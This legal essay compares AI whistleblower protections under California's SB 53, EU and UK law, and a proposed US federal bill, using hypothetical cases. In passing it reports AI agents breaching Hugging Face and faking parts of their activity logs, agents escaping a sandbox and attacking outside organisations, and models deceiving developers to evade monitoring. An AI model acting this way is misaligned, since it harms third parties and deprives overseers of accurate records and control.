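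## California's SB 53

AI companies can rewrite or ignore most of the promises in their whistleblowing policies, but California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made a few of those promises legal duties since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects some staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if the danger breaks no law. The Act also requires developers to publish information about their models' risks and report serious incidents to the state, and employees may report breaches of those duties too.

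### How the law became narrower

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Mission Local reports that the bill would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies and a kill switch for their models. Newsom then convened the working group whose draft report Bullock and Arnold criticised. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a later guide to SB 53, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Employees can help check these claims because they know what happened before the company wrote them.

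The AI Whistleblower Initiative, in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, praised the working group's experts for explaining why whistleblowers matter but thought they had neglected international best practice. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), the experts wanted to protect contractors and third parties as well as employees, but late bargaining with the industry narrowed who was covered.

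The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written days before the legislature finished with the bill, lists the concessions lawmakers had made to opponents since the committee last considered it. They had removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They had also cut the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

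Wiener defends SB 53 in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* by saying he needed a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. That was a real constraint after the veto of SB 1047, and it may well explain the smaller fines and the missing audits. It is less clear why protecting contractors would have endangered the whole bill, since New York already protects individual contractors in every industry.

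### Who may report, and about what

The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They bind frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main protection goes to a "covered employee", whom the text reproduced by FindLaw defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

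- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out of the company, and this leads to death, injury, or damage to or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

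This list determines which jobs carry protection, not what employees in those jobs can report. A covered employee can report a danger long before anyone is hurt. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, therefore misreads the law when he complains that a concern should not have to end in one of these disasters before an employee can raise it.

Covered employees may report any violation of the Act's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The second category resembles the federal wording that Bullock and Arnold recommended, but it is much narrower because the danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

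A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. All this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
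- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Under Section 1107.2, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so an accident whose only effect was to reduce a company's market value by $2 billion would not qualify.

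The employee can be mistaken, as long as they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a danger or violation. Section 1102.5 uses the same test. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this standard as friendly to whistleblowers. But it is hard to apply to a new technology. An evaluator might reasonably think that misuse of a model could kill anywhere from 10 to 500 people, and the Act does not explain how likely the higher numbers must be to meet the standard.

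### Where a report can go

The Act protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even in an emergency, or to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reports a violation of law to that office, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

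Luskin thinks it is unclear whether the Act means California's Attorney General or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, since the same official must send the state legislature an annual summary of these reports. A more serious problem, which both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI raise, is that a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority". Until a court decides, an employee who wants to warn Congress would be safer sending the same information to a federal agency or the Attorney General first.

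Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the outside channels for having no confidentiality requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that an older law makes officials keep a hotline caller's identity and employer confidential during their initial review, though this does not cover the period after the review. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Attorney General may share a covered employee's report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but the public cannot obtain the report through a records request.

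This gives companies most of the secrecy they asked for, since the report stays with officials and competitors cannot read it. But the report may have no effect. The law protects an employee who warns of a lawful but catastrophic danger, yet nobody clearly has the power to act on the warning. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

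### Contracts and notices

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that stops a covered employee from making these reports. It also bars the developer from signing a contract that stops a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 itself does not include the word "contract" and may not cover an individual NDA, so it is still unclear whether it protects other employees who have signed one.

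The new section also has no exception for trade secrets, unlike section 1102.5, so a covered employee who gives the Attorney General secret test results seems better protected than under the older law. A company could still try a federal trade-secret claim if the employee reported a danger without suspecting a legal violation, because the federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations. Whether California's ban on retaliation would defeat such a claim is untested.

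OpenAI's old exit agreement would have violated SB 53 to the extent that it kept a covered employee from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. But the Act would not have stopped OpenAI from forbidding those who signed to criticize it in the press.

Employers must also tell covered employees about these rights. They can either display a notice at work and give an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. To do this properly, a company has to decide which employees are covered. An employee who received the notice would then have useful evidence if the company later argued that they weren't covered.

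### Three people report the same danger

Suppose a company's newest model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, gives expert help with making a chemical weapon. A safety evaluator, an engineer who maintains the payroll software and a contracted tester all see test results showing this in a shared document. Managers release the model anyway, and all three write to the Attorney General.

In the first version, they fear an attack that would kill 40 people, seriously injure few others and do little damage to property. In the second, they fear an attack that would kill 60. The release breaks no law in either version. In the third, the number of deaths doesn't matter. The company's published safety framework requires an outside review before release, but the company skipped the review and announced that it had followed the framework. As a large frontier developer, with more than $500 million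 in annual revenue, it has broken SB 53 both by not following its framework and by falsely saying that it had.

| | 40 deaths feared | 60 deaths feared | Breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Not protected | Protected (section 1107.1) | Protected (sections 1107.1 and 1102.5) |
| Payroll engineer | Not protected | Not protected | Protected (section 1102.5) |
| Contracted tester | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

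The table covers only these two statutes. The two employees might also have a claim under the common law, though that law is uncertain. Serious injuries also count towards the 50, so if the attack in the first version killed 40 people and seriously injured another 11, the evaluator would have protection after all.

The payroll engineer can safely report that the company lied about a review, but can't safely report that its model could help kill 60 people. The engineer could pass the results to the evaluator, who could safely report them, but SB 53 doesn't protect that conversation either. A sensible lawyer would look for a breach of the Act that the engineer could report along with the danger.

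The tester is unprotected in every case, although contractors often do this kind of work. Contractors might still claim protection in two ways. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue that they are legally an employee. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, by the employers' law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to check their contractors' practices too, because California defines "employee" and joint employers broadly. But a tester with a three-week contract could not count on either argument.

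The third column also depends on how the company wrote its framework. If the company had promised only to "consider" an outside review, the engineer would have had nothing illegal to report. The Act therefore creates the incentive Bullock and Arnold warned about, which is to write weak policies. It does require a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

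### The anonymous channel

Only large frontier developers must provide an internal reporting channel. A covered employee must be able to use it anonymously to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and the company must update them every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. In practice, the company therefore needs a messaging system that lets it reply to employees without knowing who they are.

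At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This improves on policies under which the board hears about a concern only if a manager decides to escalate it. OpenAI sets no deadline for its review of AI safety concerns, so the monthly update improves on its policy too. Still, a company could meet every deadline and release a model a week after receiving a warning about it, before sending the first update.

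The Act requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word. A company could let its own lawyers run the channel, and nothing expressly forbids it from trying to identify who sent a report. That may be easy if only a few dozen people are covered. The Institute for Law & AI also noticed that an employee needs only a "good faith" belief to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. An honest employee who misunderstands a test result could use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company fires them.

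### Suing the company

As in Wallen Lawson's case against PPG, a covered employee who alleges retaliation need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The employee can also ask for a quick court order while the case continues. According to the text on FindLaw, the court should grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. This could be the most useful remedy in the Act, because a retaliation case can take years and the model may be obsolete by the time it ends. The order cannot protect the employee from discipline for unrelated conduct, which companies often give as their reason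 for punishing an employee.

An employee who wins a claim can recover lawyers' fees. The Act does not mention back pay, reinstatement or damages, and Luskin expects years of litigation about them. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees can pursue damages for any harm suffered, and the Institute for Law & AI also expects damages to be available. Both are probably right, since the Act preserves every other remedy in California law. Luskin also objects that companies can still require employees to take these disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court.

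The fine is the weakest part of SB 53's whistleblower protections. Section 1107.1 sets none of its own, and the Institute for Law & AI cites the existing $10,000 maximum for whistleblower violations. In August 2026, OpenAI took in that much revenue about every eight seconds. A company that breaks the Act's transparency rules can owe up to $1 million per violation, so failing to publish a document could cost a hundred times as much as punishing the employee who reported it. Damages for a researcher who lost valuable equity could be far larger than either fine, but an employee has to sue and win to get them.

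### Are the limits justified?

Because SB 53 already requires reasonable cause, protecting only covered employees mostly excludes people who understand the risks, such as a researcher who trains models but has no responsibility for safety. The main reason for the limit is that covered employees understand the risks best, whereas a payroll engineer could easily mistake an ordinary test failure for a catastrophe. But someone who doesn't understand a test would struggle to meet the reasonable cause requirement.

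How many employees the law protects depends on how courts read "responsible". The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. The broadest reading could include everyone in information security, since they help protect the model weights, while the narrowest would include only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Employees have to guess which reading a court will adopt before deciding whether to speak up.

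The 50-person threshold makes more sense for the Act's safety frameworks than for whistleblowing. A company cannot write a plan for every possible accident, so lawmakers had to decide which dangers its framework must address. But it burdens the company very little if an evaluator tells the Attorney General about a danger to 49 people. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

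The threshold will probably matter least for biological weapons, since an outbreak that could kill 40 people could usually kill many more. It matters more for accidents, such as an AI agent interfering with one hospital's computers. The single-incident rule causes a similar problem. If a model helped hundreds of unconnected poisoners kill one person each, no single incident would reach 50 deaths.

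SB 53 also leaves a gap for crimes that people commit with AI. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a covered employee who learns that criminals are directing the model to attack power stations may have no catastrophic risk to report. By contrast, expert-level help with weapons counts even when a person asks for it. Defenders of the law would probably say that ordinary criminal law covers such cyberattacks, but it may not cover a company that only built the tool, and a warning from inside the company would be useful in that case.

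### Which companies are frontier developers?

In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the Act's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and that only OpenAI was known to be a large frontier developer. Google, Meta and Anthropic may also have passed the threshold, but the Act does not require companies to publish how much computing they used. An employee could therefore be unsure whether the Act covers their employer.

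In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. "Most" suggests that at least one used more, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. A company also qualifies when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Anthropic is therefore probably a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

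A covered employee at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic danger from a model below the 10^26 threshold, because Section 1107 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "foundation models", a broad term for general-purpose models of any size. However, the duties to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries apply only to "frontier models" above the threshold. If most of Anthropic's models are below it, the company can say much less about them without breaking the Act, and its employees have fewer violations to report. Those who are not covered employees lose the most, because they can safely report only violations.

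Kaplan's figures also weaken the case for using computing power to decide which models the law covers. Computing power is easy to measure, and in 2025 it was a reasonable way to spare small companies. If developers can now advance the frontier with less of it, the law may not cover some of the models it was written for. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

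### The first year

It appears that in 2026 no court interpreted the whistleblower sections, the Attorney General announced no case under them, and the legislature did not amend them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised system for auditing AI. The laws may eventually provide some of the independent checking that SB 53 lost.

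The Act's first big test was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED added that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion is doubtful, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack. Mission Local reported that METR's investigation found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state could have argued that the agents had deceived their developer, though it would also have needed to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

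SB 53 allowed OpenAI's employees to report more than it required the company to report. Before the attack, a covered employee who reasonably feared that escaped agents could do more than $1 billion of damage could have warned the Attorney General and been legally protected, even if no harm had yet occurred. No employee is publicly known to have done so.

At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Newsom's office replied to critics that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI's leaders have since called for strengthening it.

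In mid-November the state sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted documents. If that is true, the state needs employees who can tell it what to ask for. Days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued five AI developers in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups could not have sought SB 53's fines, which only the Attorney General can seek.

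From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary must combine and anonymise the information and leave out anything that would endanger an employee's confidentiality, a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill required the Attorney General to publish the summary. The final law requires the office only to send it to the legislature and the governor. The summary does not cover reports from people who are not covered employees, so it would not include a payroll engineer's warning about a false safety claim.

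## European and British law

European Union law covers more people than SB 53, which leaves out contractors and most employees. It protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through their work, and sometimes lets them take it to the press. The main rules are in *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Member states had to pass national laws to put it into effect by December 2021, and may protect whistleblowers more than it requires.

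### Whom the Directive protects

The Directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, anyone working for a contractor or supplier, shareholders, directors, volunteers and trainees. It also covers former staff and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. People who help a whistleblower in confidence have the same protection against retaliation, as do colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish instead. If the payroll engineer and contracted tester in the chemical-weapon example worked in the EU, their jobs would not exclude them from protection.

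The Directive's material scope is narrower, because a report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, privacy or network security. But a breach includes conduct that follows the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, and people may also report a breach that has not happened yet but very probably will. Some countries go further, such as France, which also protects reports of threats to the public interest. People who make an honest mistake keep their protection under the Directive, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the Directive's scope.

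### Going to the company, an authority or the press

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, and each member state must name authorities that accept reports. Whistleblowers can choose either, though member states should encourage them to try the company first if it can deal with the problem and they see no risk of retaliation. The company must report back within three months. An authority has the same deadline, or six months in justified cases.

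The Directive also protects some people who go public. SB 53 never does, and neither would the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. At least one of these conditions must apply:

- The person has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline.
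- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

This resembles the right that signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter wanted, but with clearer limits. An employee who has told only the company cannot go to a newspaper just because three months have passed. Whistleblowers may reveal trade secrets only if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose the breach, so publishing a model's weights to prove it failed a test would almost never qualify. But "appropriate action" is still vague and, as with the letter, a whistleblower might go public merely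 because an authority had investigated and disagreed with them.

### Proving retaliation

In California, an employee has to show that a report contributed to their dismissal before the company has to prove anything. Under the Directive, an employee only has to show that they made a protected report and then suffered some harm. The court must then presume that the employer was retaliating, unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds", such as firing the employee for bad work.

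The Directive treats industry-wide blacklisting as retaliation, which matters in AI because the field has few leading employers. Contracts cannot waive the Directive's protections, even by requiring arbitration. OpenAI's old exit agreement therefore could not have stopped a former employee in Paris from making a protected report, though the Directive would not have prevented the agreement from banning criticism that revealed no breach.

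### Article 87 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, deals with whistleblowers in a single sentence. Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

Its value depends on what the Act requires. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, so the Act probably covers some Claude models that SB 53 misses. These duties can also cover dangers that would otherwise break no law. If a company releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, a tester in Paris could reasonably argue that the company failed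 in its duty to reduce the risk.

Protection under Article 87 began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Until then, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act had protection only if the report also exposed a breach of another law that the Directive covered, such as a privacy law. On the same day, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the duties of those models' makers.

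Less than a week earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended the Act. The amendments left Article 87 unchanged but affected what staff can report. They postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until those dates, an employee who finds that such a system does not meet these requirements will usually have no breach of the Act to report. The amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and let it inspect the company's EU offices and question staff about those systems.

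### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). This was more than eight months before Article 87 took effect. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that the Commission acknowledged the gap in legal protection and stressed the tool's encryption.

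The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, includes contractors and shareholders among them. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous while they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities.

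The Commission does not appear to have published figures on the tool's use. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on reports to their own authorities, if those statistics are available centrally, but the AI Office has no such duty. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AI staff trust the tool or even know about it.

The EU's AI Office could use whistleblowers' help. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office questioned OpenAI and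 Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

### Two engineers and one incident

Suppose a US company sells one of its most capable models in Europe and also uses it as an agent in its own work. The agent breaks into a German factory's network and wrecks several million euros' worth of machinery. Nobody is hurt, and the company does not report the incident to any authority. An engineer in its Paris office and a colleague in San Francisco read about it in an internal chat.

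The Paris engineer has reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken its duty to report a serious incident. They can safely report this to the company, the relevant French authority or the AI Office, and can hand over internal records needed to show the breach, provided they did not commit a crime to get them. They should not normally go to a newspaper first, but if the agent is still running and may attack another factory, the danger could be imminent enough to justify it.

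The company might reply that the AI Act does not cover the incident. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) raises the same doubt about a report that OpenAI filed. In this example the model is already on sale, so the exclusion is unlikely to help the company. Even if the model were unreleased, the engineer would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applied, and the experts' disagreement would make those grounds easier to show.

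The colleague in San Francisco can send the same report through the AI Office's tool, but may have no legal protection if the company finds out and fires them. The Directive defines "worker" by reference to the EU's rules on free movement and has no express provision for staff based elsewhere. California law adds little protection. Section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law, and failing to report an incident to the AI Office is not one. The company probably didn't have to report the incident to California either, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

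The colleague could argue that the break-in violated a US computer-crime law, but such laws generally require intent. The colleague would have a better case if the company were a large frontier developer whose published safety framework promised to report such incidents, since breaking that promise would violate SB 53. Otherwise, it is safest for the engineer in Paris to make the report.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

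The Directive and Article 87 are not part of British law, so staff at Google DeepMind in London rely mainly on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales. According to the UK government's guidance *Whistleblowing*, to be protected, workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows past, present or likely future wrongdoing of a listed kind.

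The UK government's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* lists endangering health and safety separately from crimes and breaches of legal obligations, so a danger counts even if it breaks no law. The Employment Rights Act covers danger to "any individual", with no equivalent of SB 53's 50-person threshold. A tester in London could report the biological-weapons result to a manager without identifying a rule the company had broken. The company might argue that an attack was possible but not "likely". The tester could answer that only the danger must be likely, not the deaths, but no tribunal appears to have decided this in an AI case.

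The Employment Rights Act also applies wherever the wrongdoing happens and whichever country's law it breaks. An engineer in London could therefore tell their employer about a breach of the EU's AI Act or of SB 53 and be protected.

British law protects fewer people than EU law. The Serious Fraud Office's *Information for whistleblowers* lists employees, contractors, trainees and agency staff as protected, but the whistleblowing charity Protect notes that the law leaves out self-employed people, non-executive directors and volunteers. A contracted tester may therefore have to prove that they are a worker and not an independent business. Dismissed employees also face a harder test than in California, because the disclosure must be the main reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing factor.

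Workers in Britain normally report to their employer, but the law firm Kingsley Napley says they can also go to a "prescribed person", an official body named in law, such as the Health and Safety Executive or the Financial Conduct Authority. Britain has no general AI regulator, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not appear to be one of these bodies. The Health and Safety Executive might accept a warning about a dangerous model, but it is unlikely to have the experts to assess it.

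British law also protects some disclosures to the press. Workers must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. They must normally also meet one of these conditions:

- They have already told their employer or a prescribed person.
- They reasonably expect retaliation if they do.
- No suitable prescribed person exists, and they reasonably expect that someone will hide or destroy the evidence if they tell the employer.

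The Employment Rights Act drops these extra conditions if the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious. A danger of mass deaths should meet that standard, although a tribunal could still find it unreasonable to have gone to a newspaper. The EU's AI Office is presumably not a prescribed person, so a London engineer who used its whistleblowing tool would have to satisfy the same rules as one who called a journalist.

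### Proposals for reform in Britain

The most useful reform for Google DeepMind's staff would probably be to add a prescribed person (an official recipient of whistleblowing reports) that understands AI, since the law already lets staff report danger but gives them few suitable places to do so. A 2025 government review recorded concerns about gaps in the list of prescribed persons, according to BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*. The review also recorded a suggestion to protect anyone who raises a concern in the public interest, whatever their employment status. This change would help contracted testers and job applicants.

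Protect (2025) wants a law requiring employers to investigate whistleblowers' concerns, a statutory code of practice and a Whistleblowing Commissioner. The House of Lords added a duty to investigate to the Employment Rights Bill, but the Commons rejected it. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The Employment Rights Bill*, the duty would have applied to any employer with at least 50 staff, which would have included Google DeepMind. The Act that Parliament passed added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing from April 2026, but this does not help someone who wants to warn about a model.

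On 12 October 2026 the British government opened a new consultation on the whole whistleblowing framework, which closes on 8 January 2027. The consultation document, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), also proposes that the Serious Fraud Office pay people who report economic crime, wherever they live. As with the SEC's awards, an employee of an AI company might qualify by exposing a fraud on investors, but probably not by showing that a model was dangerous.

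Some lawyers oppose the payments. In *'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), Jo Mackie of the law firm Michelmores calls the scheme "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question the whistleblower's motives. Others worry that rewards would damage trust inside companies. The American experience is more encouraging on this point, because most people who received SEC awards had also raised their concerns with their employer.

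## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced a Senate bill, S.1792, to protect people who report dangers from AI anywhere in the United States. Grassley had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements the year before. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R.3460. Neither bill has become law.

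### Whom it would protect, and for what

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for their work. The bill doesn't set a minimum for computing power or revenue, or restrict coverage by job. In the chemical-weapon example, it would protect both the payroll engineer and the contracted tester if they warned the government about the danger itself, which SB 53 does not.

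The bill protects reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law, if the breach relates to AI or happens during its development, deployment or use. It can also be a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI at or near the state of the art. An engineer who finds a model's weights on a badly protected server could report this before anyone has stolen them.

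The bill's wording about danger comes from the law for federal employees and sets no minimum number of deaths. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that can easily be tricked into carrying out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and publicly misstates its test results. The damage is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but the federal bill would probably protect an employee who reported the danger. Sayidali and colleagues make the same argument about an employee who had foreseen OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

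The danger does have to be specific. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. An evaluator could rely on the bill to report a worrying test result, but probably not to report a general belief that the industry is heading for disaster.

Employees would still be protected if they were wrong about the facts, as long as their belief was reasonable. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as acting in good faith, but the bill's text is stricter, because a sincere belief can still be unreasonable.

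### Where staff could report, and what they could win

Staff could report outside the company to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Naming members of Congress would settle the doubt under SB 53 about whether they count as a federal authority. Staff could also report inside the company to a supervisor, or to anyone else they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or stop the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or help with an official investigation, but it would not protect reports to the press or to watchdog groups.

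The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and it contains no immunity for disclosing trade secrets. The existing federal immunity applies only when someone suspects a violation of law. A company might therefore argue that an employee who gave Congress secret test results about a danger that broke no law had not acted lawfully. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

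An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not delayed the case in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Complaints to the secretary would follow the rules of proof in the federal whistleblower law for aviation, which Sarbanes-Oxley also uses. The employee would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment before the burden of proof moved to the employer. The disagreement over what "contributing factor" means, which led to Trevor Murray losing his verdict against UBS, would probably arise under this bill too.

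The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee learned or should have learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, read this as giving the employee whichever of the first two dates is later. The text doesn't say so, though the ten-year limit would be pointless if the six-year one always applied. These limits apply only to lawsuits. The aviation law allows 90 days to file the initial complaint with the Labor Department, and the bill does not clearly replace that deadline, so an employee who knows only about the six-year limit could easily miss it.

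An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed, with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into arbitration first, as it still can under SB 53. Under the bill, OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a former employee from making a protected report to Congress, but the bill would not have forbidden OpenAI to ask people to sign it.

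### Where it stands in Congress

S.1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no later action. The House bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce and remains there, according to wtfvote.us' *119-hr3460 — AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. More than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass the bill in a letter dated 10 June 2025, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

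In June 2026 Grassley and his co-sponsor Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues think this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extends the protections to contractors, but S.1792 already covers them.

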